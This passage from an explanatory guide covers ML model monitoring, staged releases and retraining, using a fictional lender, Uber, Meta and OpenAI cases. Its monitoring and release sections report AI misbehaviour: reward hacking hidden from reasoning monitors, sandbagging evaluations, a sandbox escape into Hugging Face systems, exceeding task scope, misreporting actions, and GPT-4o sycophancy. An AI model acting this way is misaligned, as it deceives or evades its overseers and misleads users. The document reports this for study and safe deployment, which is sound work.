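Clarify raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90, so this reversal triggers one. If only the top two inputs swap places, the score is 0.91 and Clarify raises no alert, even though debt ratio has replaced credit score as the most important input.

The formula uses the live attributions only to rank the inputs. If credit score rose to 0.90 while debt ratio fell to 0.06 and income to 0.04, the ranking would be unchanged and the formula's score would still be 1. A lender that wants to know when its model is relying heavily on a single input therefore also needs limits on the individual attributions. The alert doesn't name the input that changed (AWS, *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*), but the tool publishes each input's average attribution as a separate metric (AWS,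 *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*).

Amazon closed the monitoring service that includes this check to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* lists attribution drift among the problems the suggested replacement can detect, but gives no steps for setting up that check.

### Does attribution drift give early warning?

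Until a model is retrained, it computes the same function, so its attributions can change only if its inputs do. Attribution monitoring therefore misses a change that affects only how inputs relate to outcomes, as do drift statistics that compare inputs.

Monitoring attributions may still give early warning of some gradual changes. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied models that classify networks, such as webs of payments between accounts. Their models could often recognize a case from either of two patterns. When one pattern faded, the attributions moved to the other while the predictions stayed correct. The predictions failed only when the second pattern faded too. A lender's model might likewise start relying on card balances if late payments went missing from credit files.

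The researchers counted a model as failing when its set of plausible answers no longer contained the right one about 90% of the time. In four kinds of gradual change, with a batch of 64 networks at each step, the attributions raised an alarm 8 to 14.5 steps before the model failed. When both patterns collapsed together, there was no advance warning. The warning also depended on the model having learned a good second pattern. Among 30 models trained in the same way, the 18 that had learned one gave a median warning of 20.5 steps, while for the other 12 the typical alarm came 3.5 steps too late. When the background links in the networks became denser, the main signal raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs, although the model failed in every one. A second signal, based on how attribution was spread across types of link, detected that change.

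Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that attributions could be misleading about whether a model's performance had dropped. They added random noise to the inputs of tree-based models and compared the TreeSHAP rankings before and after. On one artificial data set, AUROC fell by about 10 points, but the five most important inputs stayed in the same order, so an alarm based on ranking changes would have missed the loss. On consumer-spending data, only two of the ten most important inputs kept their rank, so the alarm would have gone off even though AUROC barely moved, from 87.0% to 86.6%.

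They also altered age and race in criminal-justice records used to predict reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the change, so checking that list would not have revealed the problem.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining attributions with other detectors and calling for an audit if any of them reacts. Their system called for an audit in every test they tabulated, but the data had drifted in all of those tests. They acknowledge that false alarms still need testing, so it isn't clear how often a team would have to investigate one.

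### When the explanation itself is wrong

Correlated inputs make $v(S)$ ambiguous. Suppose the lender's model uses the debt ratio and ignores total debt, but the two always move together. To compute $v$ for total debt alone, software can average the model's scores over applicants with the same total debt. They also have the same debt ratio, so the model appears to respond to total debt, and each input gets half the credit. Alternatively, the software can draw the missing debt ratio at random from all applicants. Total debt then correctly gets no credit, but the model has to score combinations that don't occur in real applicants. The second method is safer for letters to applicants, because the reasons must be factors the model scored. The first may be better for an analyst who wants to know what kind of borrower is driving a change.

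Some attributions also vary from one run to the next. LIME, another popular method, explains a prediction by randomly altering the inputs and fitting a simple model to the results. Zafar and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they could not have told whether a change came from drift or from this randomness. A team that uses a randomized method should run it several times on the same data and set the alarm limit above the variation between runs.

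A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one can also produce reasons that the complex one never used. In the reoffending experiment, age was among the imitation's top five inputs before the drift but not afterwards, even though the original model had not changed. If an imitation matches the lender's model on 95% of applicants, the other 5% may well be close to the cut-off, where a wrong reason matters most.

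Even an accurate explanation may not help people find a model's faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model weighed its two or eight inputs, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. The participants were not professional analysts, but a lender that adds attributions to its reviewers' screens should still test whether reviewers catch more planted errors with them than without.

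### Reasoning and activations in language models

The lender's letter-writing assistant has to take the reasons for a refusal from the loan model's attributions, not from its own reasoning, because the loan model made the decision. Developers can monitor two other signals for faults in the assistant's own work. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to open a file the task doesn't require. Developers can also monitor activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize those that accompany a particular behavior, such as deception.

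A model's written reasoning can be very useful for detecting misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of systematic cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. They advise against training a model to make its reasoning look good, because the model can then keep cheating while its reasoning shows less evidence of it.

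But models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. One plausible explanation for both results is that a model has to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, but can use a hint without mentioning it. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good reason to raise an alarm, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

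Probes don't depend on what a model writes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones in their tests, but they judged it too weak to be a robust defense. At that false-alarm rate, the lender would get about 30 false alarms a day from 3,000 letters. If three letters were deceptive, about one alarm in eleven would be real. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) found that probes can lose accuracy when live inputs differ from their training data, the same drift that affects other models.

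The lender may have neither signal if it rents its language model. Suppliers often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and customers usually can't see activations. The lender would then have to rely on its own checks of the finished letters and on the supplier's monitoring.

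## How is a new model released in stages?

Suppose the lender has trained model 13 to replace model 12. If it switched all 10,000 daily applications to the new model at once, a fault its tests missed could produce thousands of wrong decisions before anyone noticed. A staged release lets the lender look for faults while few or no applicants depend on the new model.

### From past data to every applicant

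The number of stages varies between companies. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) describes four: an offline check, a shadow run, a canary, and full release after a set period without problems. The lender uses six, because it also wants a large randomised comparison and has to wait a long time to see whether borrowers default.

| Stage | Applicants affected | What it can reveal | The lender moves on if |
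|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | None | Lower accuracy on past loans, or wider gaps between groups | Model 13 does at least as well as model 12 overall and in each group |
| Shadow run | None | Crashes, slow answers, missing inputs, odd disagreements with model 12 | A week passes without a technical fault, and staff can explain the largest disagreements |
| Canary, 1% of traffic | 100 a day | Serious faults in decisions or in the software that uses them | No tripwire goes off in two weeks |
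| Randomised comparison, 50% | 5,000 a day | Moderate differences in lending, missed first payments and complaints | The results rule out a loss larger than a preset limit |
| Wider release, 95% | 9,500 a day | Problems that appear only under full load | The servers keep up at the busiest hours |
| Waiting period | 9,500 a day | Slow harms, such as extra defaults | Defaults are no higher than under model 12 after several months |

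An offline test of a loan model affects nobody, but a test of an agent with access to computer systems might. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under test had earlier escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In the shadow run, model 13 scores the same live applications as model 12, but only model 12's scores are used. This tests the new model under real working conditions, which can change its outputs. Wu and Xu ran one language model on 500 prompts, first one at a time and then in batches of 50, as a busy server would. The most likely first token changed on 1% of the prompts because the computer rounded its sums differently. An offline test that runs prompts one at a time would therefore measure slightly different behavior from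 what users get.

If the two loan models disagree on 300 of a day's 10,000 decisions, staff can read a sample of those 300 and skip the 9,700 on which the models agree. But the lender won't learn whether applicants whom only model 13 would approve would have repaid their loans, because model 12 refuses them. Shadowing an agent takes more care. If the letter-writing assistant can update customer files, its shadow copy has to work with simulated tools, or both copies will change the real files.

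The canary is the first stage in which model 13's decisions take effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a canary as a controlled experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and blocks the new one if it does significantly worse. Comparing the two versions on the same day is better than comparing the new one with a fixed limit, because a Monday rush or a bank outage affects both. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) found such comparisons more useful than fixed limits for faults that build up slowly or depend on traffic. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Netflix monitors its canaries continuously, stops bad ones automatically, and uses sequential tests so that repeated checks don't cause extra false alarms.

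A simultaneous comparison doesn't solve every problem that drift causes, because the new model may have learned from corrupted data. Sadeghian and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied canaries for models retrained in response to drift. They tried a two-stage canary as part of a wider test of when to retrain and when to roll back.

The randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, uses the same random assignment on more people. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from a canary by purpose: a canary compares quality, speed and cost, while an A/B test measures effects on the business. The lender has to choose its measure carefully because the models approve different applicants. Suppose each model gets 5,000 applicants. Model 12 approves 1,500 loans, of which 60 default (4%). Model 13 approves 1,000 loans, of which 30 default (3%).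 Model 13 has the lower default rate, but it also made 470 fewer loans that were repaid. Profit per applicant would reflect both effects, unlike the default rate per loan.

During the wider release and the waiting period, the lender leaves 5% of applicants on model 12. Without this comparison group, it could not tell whether a rise in defaults came from model 13 or from the economy. The drawback is that these applicants keep getting decisions from a model the lender believes is worse.

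### Keeping each user on one version

If the lender chose a model at random for every application, someone refused in the morning could apply again in the afternoon and get approved. Brokers would soon learn to resubmit refused applications. The two versions would also be harder to compare, because some people would have dealt with both.

The usual solution is a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The lender calculates

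$$b = \text{hash}(\text{release name} + \text{applicant ID}) \bmod 100$$

which gives each applicant a number from 0 to 99. In a 1% canary, applicants with the number 0 get model 13. To reach 50%, the lender adds the numbers 1 to 49, so nobody already on model 13 goes back to model 12. Including the release name reshuffles everyone for the next release. Otherwise the same 1% of people would be the first to try every new model, including all the bad ones.

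The company also has to decide what counts as one user. Each device counts as one user in the streaming-video canaries in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). That would not work for the lender, because someone could apply once on a phone and again on a laptop and be counted as two users.

The drawback, as with Anthropic's "sticky" routing in 2025, is that any faults in model 13 fall on the same people each time.

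### How many cases does a release need?

Suppose 92% of the letters from the lender's writing assistant give the correct reasons for a refusal, and the lender wants to know if a new version has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracy rates, the number of labelled letters needed from each version is about

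$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1636}{0.0004} \approx 3{,}200$$

A standard correction, used because errors come in whole numbers, raises this to about 3,300, so staff would have to check 6,600 letters in all. The assistant writes 3,000 letters a day, so a 1% canary would take 110 days to produce its 3,300 and a 10% canary would take 11. Detecting a difference half as large, one percentage point, would require roughly four times as many letters.

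The wait is much longer for the loan model. The lender makes about 3,000 loans a day, so a 1% canary again needs 110 days to reach 3,300 loans, and a default on the last of those can't appear for another 120 days.

A shadow run can need far fewer labels, because both versions handle the same cases. Suppose both versions of the assistant write a letter for each applicant. Only the old version gets the reasons right for 3% of applicants, and only the new one does for 1%. The accuracy gap is still two points, but a paired test needs about 780 applicants, or 1,560 letters.

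Rare harms need a different calculation. If a fault seriously harms one applicant in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ applicants is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

The chance of at least one harmful case reaches 95% at about 30,000 applicants. With 100 applicants a day in a 1% canary, the lender would need 300 days to reach that number. A 10% canary would take 30 days, but just as many people would have to go through the new model. Even if a harmful case occurs, someone has to recognise it, and a single case doesn't show that model 13 is worse than model 12.

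A canary without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If $n$ cases pass without harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After two weeks and 1,400 applicants without harm, that upper limit is 0.21%, or 21 people a day once the model scores everyone.

Small canaries are also poor at revealing problems in small groups. If 2% of applicants are recent immigrants, a 1% canary includes two of them a day. A small canary also can't show how the servers will handle full load or how brokers will behave once they learn what the new model approves. Canaries are very good at revealing gross faults, though. If a bug corrupts one decision in ten, the canary will produce about ten wrong decisions on the first day, while a full release would produce about 1,000. For rare harms, the lender would do better to construct difficult applications and run thousands of them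 through the model offline.

### Uber's automated releases

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the release system the company introduced in the first half of 2025. Uber uses machine learning in more than 400 ways and makes up to 15 million predictions a second. Each new model must first pass a test on past data, and many then go through a shadow run. The release starts with a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor use cross preset limits, the system automatically returns to the last good version.

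These triggers are technical, so a model that quickly returned badly wrong prices would not set any of them off. Uber therefore also monitors the model's predictions. Its default shadow run checks whether the new model's predictions are distributed differently from the old model's, and teams can add their own checks.

Uber reports that shadow runs covered over 75% of its critical online uses, and that problems that used to persist for days are now detected within hours. It also scores teams on their use of safeguards, and by mid-2025 over 75% of critical models had reached at least the intermediate level. These figures mostly measure how widely teams use the safeguards. They don't include how many bad models the system stopped or how many good ones it rolled back by mistake.

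An earlier rule from Uber, in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), calculates how fast a release may grow. If $N$ users get the new version, $\delta$ is its effect on each of them and $D$ is the data so far, the release may expand as long as

$$P(N\delta \le -C \mid D) \le R$$

where $C$ is the largest total loss the company tolerates and $R$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Say the lender accepts a 5% chance of more than 50 extra wrong decisions. If the data so far suggest no change in accuracy, with a standard error of one percentage point, then model 13 may score

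$$N = \frac{50}{1.645 \times 0.01} \approx 3{,}000$$

applicants. Once more data have halved the standard error, the limit doubles. The rule stops at 50% of users, and moving from there to everyone depends on whether the sample is large enough. In one example, Uber needed about 18,000 users across both versions to be 90% confident that a metric had not fallen by more than 3%.

Meta has published better evidence on false alarms. Its system checks every code and configuration change during release, including changes to services that run machine-learning models. A false alarm pauses or reverses a good release. KL and colleagues report that Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failed checks and broadly confirmed the figure. Teams can replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it, but most never changed the default checks,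 so improving the defaults helped most. The paper gives no comparable figure for bad releases that the checks missed, which matters because a company can always reduce false alarms by loosening its limits.

People can still take part in the decision when a release is automated. At LinkedIn, engineers reviewed the risk level and the plan before an automatic release could begin, according to *SQR* (2018).

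### OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every stage of testing.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of past conversations made the effect worse.

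Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Expert testers who talked to the model didn't identify sycophancy as a problem, but some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

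Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. They seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their usage. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh these results. It released the update and later said that decision was "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test counted thumbs-ups, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers' doubts were valuable because they came from a different kind of evidence. Willison (2025) called overruling the testers the biggest mistake.

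The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored it for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

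The waiting period therefore came after the update had reached everyone. If OpenAI had paused at 10% over the weekend, it would still have had millions of users to learn from and would have spared 90% of the people affected. The slow rollback also matters for planning, because users stay exposed to a fault until the rollback is complete.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations and give more weight to hands-on testing. Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not announced this one in advance.

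### Releasing a model to one group at a time

A company can also choose who gets a model first instead of picking users at random. This gives the company some control over misuse but makes comparisons less reliable, because the chosen users will use the model differently from everyone else.

OpenAI released GPT-2, one of its first language models, in stages by model size. In 2019 it held back the full version because it considered the model too dangerous (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). It published the smallest version that February and larger ones over the following months, ending with the full model in November. Anyone could download these models, so OpenAI could not roll them back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited this problem when he delayed a later downloadable model: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India,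 *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited who could use the model and what they could do with it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it expanded its safety testing. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

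Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in offline tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra's behavior triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol's. However, OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes good offline results less reassuring and live monitoring more important.

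OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in a program called Daybreak Access. Most paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", but users on the free and cheapest paid plans would not get access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access later to more people who defend computer systems. For large companies, OpenAI left the model switched off until an administrator enabled it, so each company could stage its own release.

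OpenAI also added monitoring that checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The short gap between customer groups suggests that the wider release depended more on a schedule than on results from the first group. A few days is enough to find common faults and bad safeguards, but probably not rare forms of misuse.

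On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily at an obstacle.

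In April 2025, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress. Less than 18 months later, similar evaluations stopped the release of a leading model. The company had promised this after the GPT-4o update, although it also had stronger reasons to be strict with a much more capable model.

### Should companies learn from live users?

The main argument for learning from live users is that offline tests can't fully predict how a model will behave in use. OpenAI makes this argument for subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and the GPT-4o case supports it, since the company recognised the problem only after release. But if the new model is better, a slow release delays its benefits for most users. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) notes that these losses add up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year. If model 13 would wrongly refuse 50 fewer applicants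 a day than model 12, keeping it at 1% for a month means about 1,500 avoidable refusals.

The main objection is that people in a live test bear risks they didn't agree to and usually don't know about. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Rolling back to the old model doesn't undo decisions people made on bad advice. Live feedback can also reward the wrong behavior, as the thumbs-up ratings did. Using volunteers solves the problem of consent, but they may not resemble other users.

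Much depends on how quickly a harm becomes visible and whether the company can reverse it. A badly worded letter is easy to correct, but a wrongful refusal is harder because the applicant may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. During a canary, the lender can prevent most of that harm by still running model 12 on the same applicants and having staff review anyone whom only model 13 would refuse. If the models disagree on 3% of decisions, staff would review at most about three people a day.

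## When a model degrades, should it be retrained, watched or rolled back?

Suppose the lender has moved everyone to model 13, and missed first payments then rise from 2.0% to 2.6%. If borrowers have become riskier, the lender should retrain the model on recent loans. If model 13 is worse than model 12, the lender should roll back to model 12. If a credit bureau is sending wrong data, the lender should get the data fixed and not retrain. Often the lender can't yet tell which has happened, and it may do best to leave the model alone and watch it more closely.

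Few automated systems choose between these responses. According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), most methods still use a static rule, such as a fixed schedule or a threshold, to decide when to retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues designed RAR (retrain, alert and rollback), a framework that gives each response its own trigger and cost. In their tests, simpler policies often did better than RAR.

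### When RAR retrains and when it waits

RAR retrains only if three conditions hold at the same time:

1. A drift detector has reported a change and estimated when it began.
2. Outcomes are known for at least 70% of the training window, which starts at the estimated beginning of the drift and covers 2,700 cases by default.
3. The live model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.

To measure the fall in accuracy, RAR compares the newest 500 labelled cases with 1,000 cases from before the change. The older set ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift, because detectors react late and can also place the start too late. On a data stream with one sudden change, this gap cut the error in the "before" accuracy from 8.1 points to 0.3. On a stream where old patterns kept returning, the error was still 31 points, so the third condition was of little use there.

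Retraining also may not help when accuracy falls. In a recession, for example, defaults might become harder for any model to predict. RAR doesn't estimate the gain from retraining in advance and relies on the canary to test whether there is one.

If the detector reports drift but one of the other conditions fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the live model running. It also alerts a person when accuracy drops or the data look unusual without a drift alarm. Each alert starts a period of closer monitoring. If the missing outcomes arrive while the drift alarm is still active, RAR checks the conditions again and may retrain the model.

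The lender would have to apply the second condition to loans, not applications, because it approves only about 30% of applicants and gets no outcomes for the rest.

### How a retrained model replaces the old one

A retrained model first handles 20% of cases, until 300 of them have outcomes. It then handles every case until 600 more have outcomes, while the old model scores the same cases in a shadow run. RAR rolls back at either stage for any of these reasons:

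- The new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin.
- The input data look corrupted for several checks in a row.
- The new model does worse than always predicting the most common outcome.
- Outcomes stop arriving and the stage runs out of time.

Comparing the new model with always predicting the most common outcome guards against replacing a model ruined by drift with one that is only slightly better. The lender could not use this check unchanged, because about 96% of its loans are repaid. Predicting "repaid" every time is therefore 96% accurate, and a very useful model for predicting defaults may not beat that. The lender would need to measure how well the model ranks or prices risk.

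A lot of disagreement between the two models is not enough reason to roll back, because after a real change a good new model should disagree with an outdated one. Disagreement can be measured without outcomes, but RAR acts on it only if the new model also gives every case the same answer while the old model's answers still vary.

Before the new model replaces the old one permanently, it has to pass a test based on McNemar's method. The test ignores cases that both models got right or both got wrong, because those cases don't favor either model. If only the new model was right on $a$ cases and only the old one on $b$ cases, the score is

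$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

and RAR promotes the new model if $z$ is at least 1. Suppose the new model alone is right on 26 of the 600 cases and the old model alone on 14. The score is $12/\sqrt{40}$, or 1.9, and the new model stays. With 22 and 18, the score is 0.6 and RAR keeps the old model.

This test is lenient, because a new model that was only as good as the old one would still pass about 16% of the time. It also can't reliably detect small gains. With 600 cases, the true gain must be at least 1.7 to 3.4 points, depending on how often exactly one model is right, for the test to detect it four times in five.

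### Waiting after a rollback

RAR blocks retraining for a while after each rollback. Otherwise it might retrain on the same data, fail the same canary and roll back again. The length of the block depends on what went wrong.

If the data were corrupted, the block lasts up to 5,000 cases and nothing can override it, because any model trained in the meantime might learn the fault. It ends early only after 200 cases in a row look clean, so that a feed that fails on and off doesn't repeatedly start and end the block.

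If the data were fine but the new model was poor, the block lasts 1,500 cases. Here a serious change in the world is a good reason to retrain sooner, so RAR allows it if accuracy has collapsed, enough outcomes are available and the data are clean. Accuracy must fall by much more than the 5 points that justify ordinary retraining, because otherwise retraining would be allowed again immediately after a failed attempt.

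Sadeghian and colleagues compared these two blocks with a single fixed block of 5,000 cases. In the planned test, neither system was blocked when the real drift arrived, so the test could not show a difference. They then built a data stream in which corruption ended 500 cases before a real change. In all 30 runs, the fixed block was still in force when the change came, while RAR's had ended 146 cases before it. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed block. But the timing favored RAR by design, and if the change had come 200 cases sooner, both systems would have been blocked. The experiment shows that a fixed block can do harm, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

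### How long a full cycle takes

The time from the start of a drift to the end of the second canary stage, counted in cases, is roughly

$$L \approx \max(L_D,\ \tau + \theta_L W) + \left(\tau + \frac{W_1}{p_1}\right) + (\tau + W_2)$$

where $L_D$ is the time the detector needs, $\tau$ the label delay, $\theta_L$ the required share of outcomes and $W$ the training window. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the numbers of labelled cases in the two canary stages, and $p_1$ is the share of traffic in the first stage. With the default delay of 800 cases, and a detector that reacts before enough labels arrive, this gives

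$$(800 + 1{,}890) + (800 + 1{,}500) + (800 + 600) = 6{,}390$$

RAR has to wait for outcomes before it retrains and again in each canary stage, so the label delay counts three times. The lender's first defaults appear after 120 days. If it waits for them, the three delays alone take 360 days, and it would need another response for the first year of a downturn. If it used missed first payments as labels instead, the three delays would take 90 days.

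A slow cycle is a problem if the world changes again before it ends. Changes were far enough apart for a full cycle on three streams, and RAR did better than retraining at every drift alarm on two of them. On the other four streams, where changes were too close together, RAR did worse on three and about equally well on the fourth. These results fit the formula, but they come from only seven streams, and one of the two wins became a loss when the researchers used a different kind of model.

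### What the responses cost

Sadeghian and colleagues score each policy by its net utility:

$$U = \text{correct predictions} - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b$$

$N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of retrains, alerts and rollbacks, and each $C$ is a cost measured in wrong predictions. By default, an alert costs 5% as much as a retrain, and a rollback 20%. Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender $500 on average, and retraining and validating a model costs $100,000. One retrain then costs as much as 200 wrong decisions, an alert as much as 10 and a rollback as much as 40.

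The formula gives all errors equal weight. This makes it a poor fit for lending, where a default usually costs more than rejecting an applicant who would have repaid.

### The test on 13 data streams

The researchers used eight public data streams, covering subjects such as electricity prices, forest types and flight delays, and made five more by adding drift or corruption to public ones. They compared RAR with six other policies:

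- do nothing
- send alerts only
- retrain every 2,700 cases
- retrain on every drift alarm
- retrain on every drift alarm, with a canary
- retrain on a drift alarm only if the expected gain exceeds the cost

RAR did less well than they expected. They had predicted that it would do at least about as well as the simpler policies everywhere, and much better when labels were scarce, retraining was heavily penalized or data were corrupted. When a retrain reduced utility as much as one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or on every alarm had or shared the highest average utility on every stream. This isn't surprising, because with that penalty a retrain raises utility even if it prevents only two errors.

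The planned tests set the cost of a retrain at 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 errors. The researchers also calculated what would happen at higher costs, and there RAR did better. On four streams, it beat doing nothing, scheduled retraining and retraining on every alarm at the same time, within these limits:

| Data stream | Cost of one retrain, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted data and then a sudden change | 41 to 1,013 |
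| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types, with a gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with a sudden change added | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, retraining is cheap enough to do all the time, and above them it is so expensive that doing nothing is better. The invented lender's figure of 200 falls within three of the four ranges. Four other streams had no such range, and for the remaining five the answer varied between runs. The researchers say they need data from real deployments to know where actual costs fall.

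The policy that weighs gains against costs was harder for RAR to beat. When one retrain counted as 1 or 10 errors, that policy did better than RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At 100 errors, RAR was ahead on five. RAR's rules don't include the cost of retraining, so adding a cost check seems an obvious improvement to try.

When each retrain was penalized as much as one error, removing the canary raised RAR's utility on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other. RAR can roll back only during a canary, so this change also removed rollback. On the forest stream, the canary had rejected many models that would have helped. Without it, RAR retrained 99 times per run instead of about 61, and got roughly 14,000 more predictions right out of 581,000.

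This is evidence against using a strict canary where retraining is cheap and routine. It is weaker evidence against canaries in general, because the researchers added drift and corrupted data to the streams but no faults in the software that runs the model, and catching such faults is a large part of a canary's purpose. If retraining were expensive, the expense of the extra 38 retrains could also outweigh their benefit.

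Rollback did poorly even in the situation it was meant for. On a stream of 539,000 cases with corruption subtle enough to pass the data checks, RAR rolled back a poor model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored about 26,000 points below a policy of retraining on every alarm. One reason is that RAR waits for only 70% of its training window, so its models learn from fewer cases. Training on fewer cases makes sense only if the older data no longer apply, and corruption doesn't make them out of date.

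RAR avoided many retrains that may have been unnecessary. On the stream with an added sudden change, it retrained a total of 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times when retraining on every alarm. Some of those retrains may have responded to real drift already in the electricity data. Still, the utility score understates how much a difference this large matters to a lender that has to validate every new model.

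*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a similar effect of cost in a separate experiment. A system that retrained only when its checks called for it never retrained on streams without drift, while a scheduled policy retrained three times. The selective system had higher overall costs under two of three kinds of drift, but the difference was no longer detectable once retraining had a real cost.

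### Acting on a limit for the error rate

Drift2Act, the system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, starts from the error rate the operator can accept. It takes a random sample of $n$ recent cases, obtains their outcomes, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate:

$$U = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}}$$

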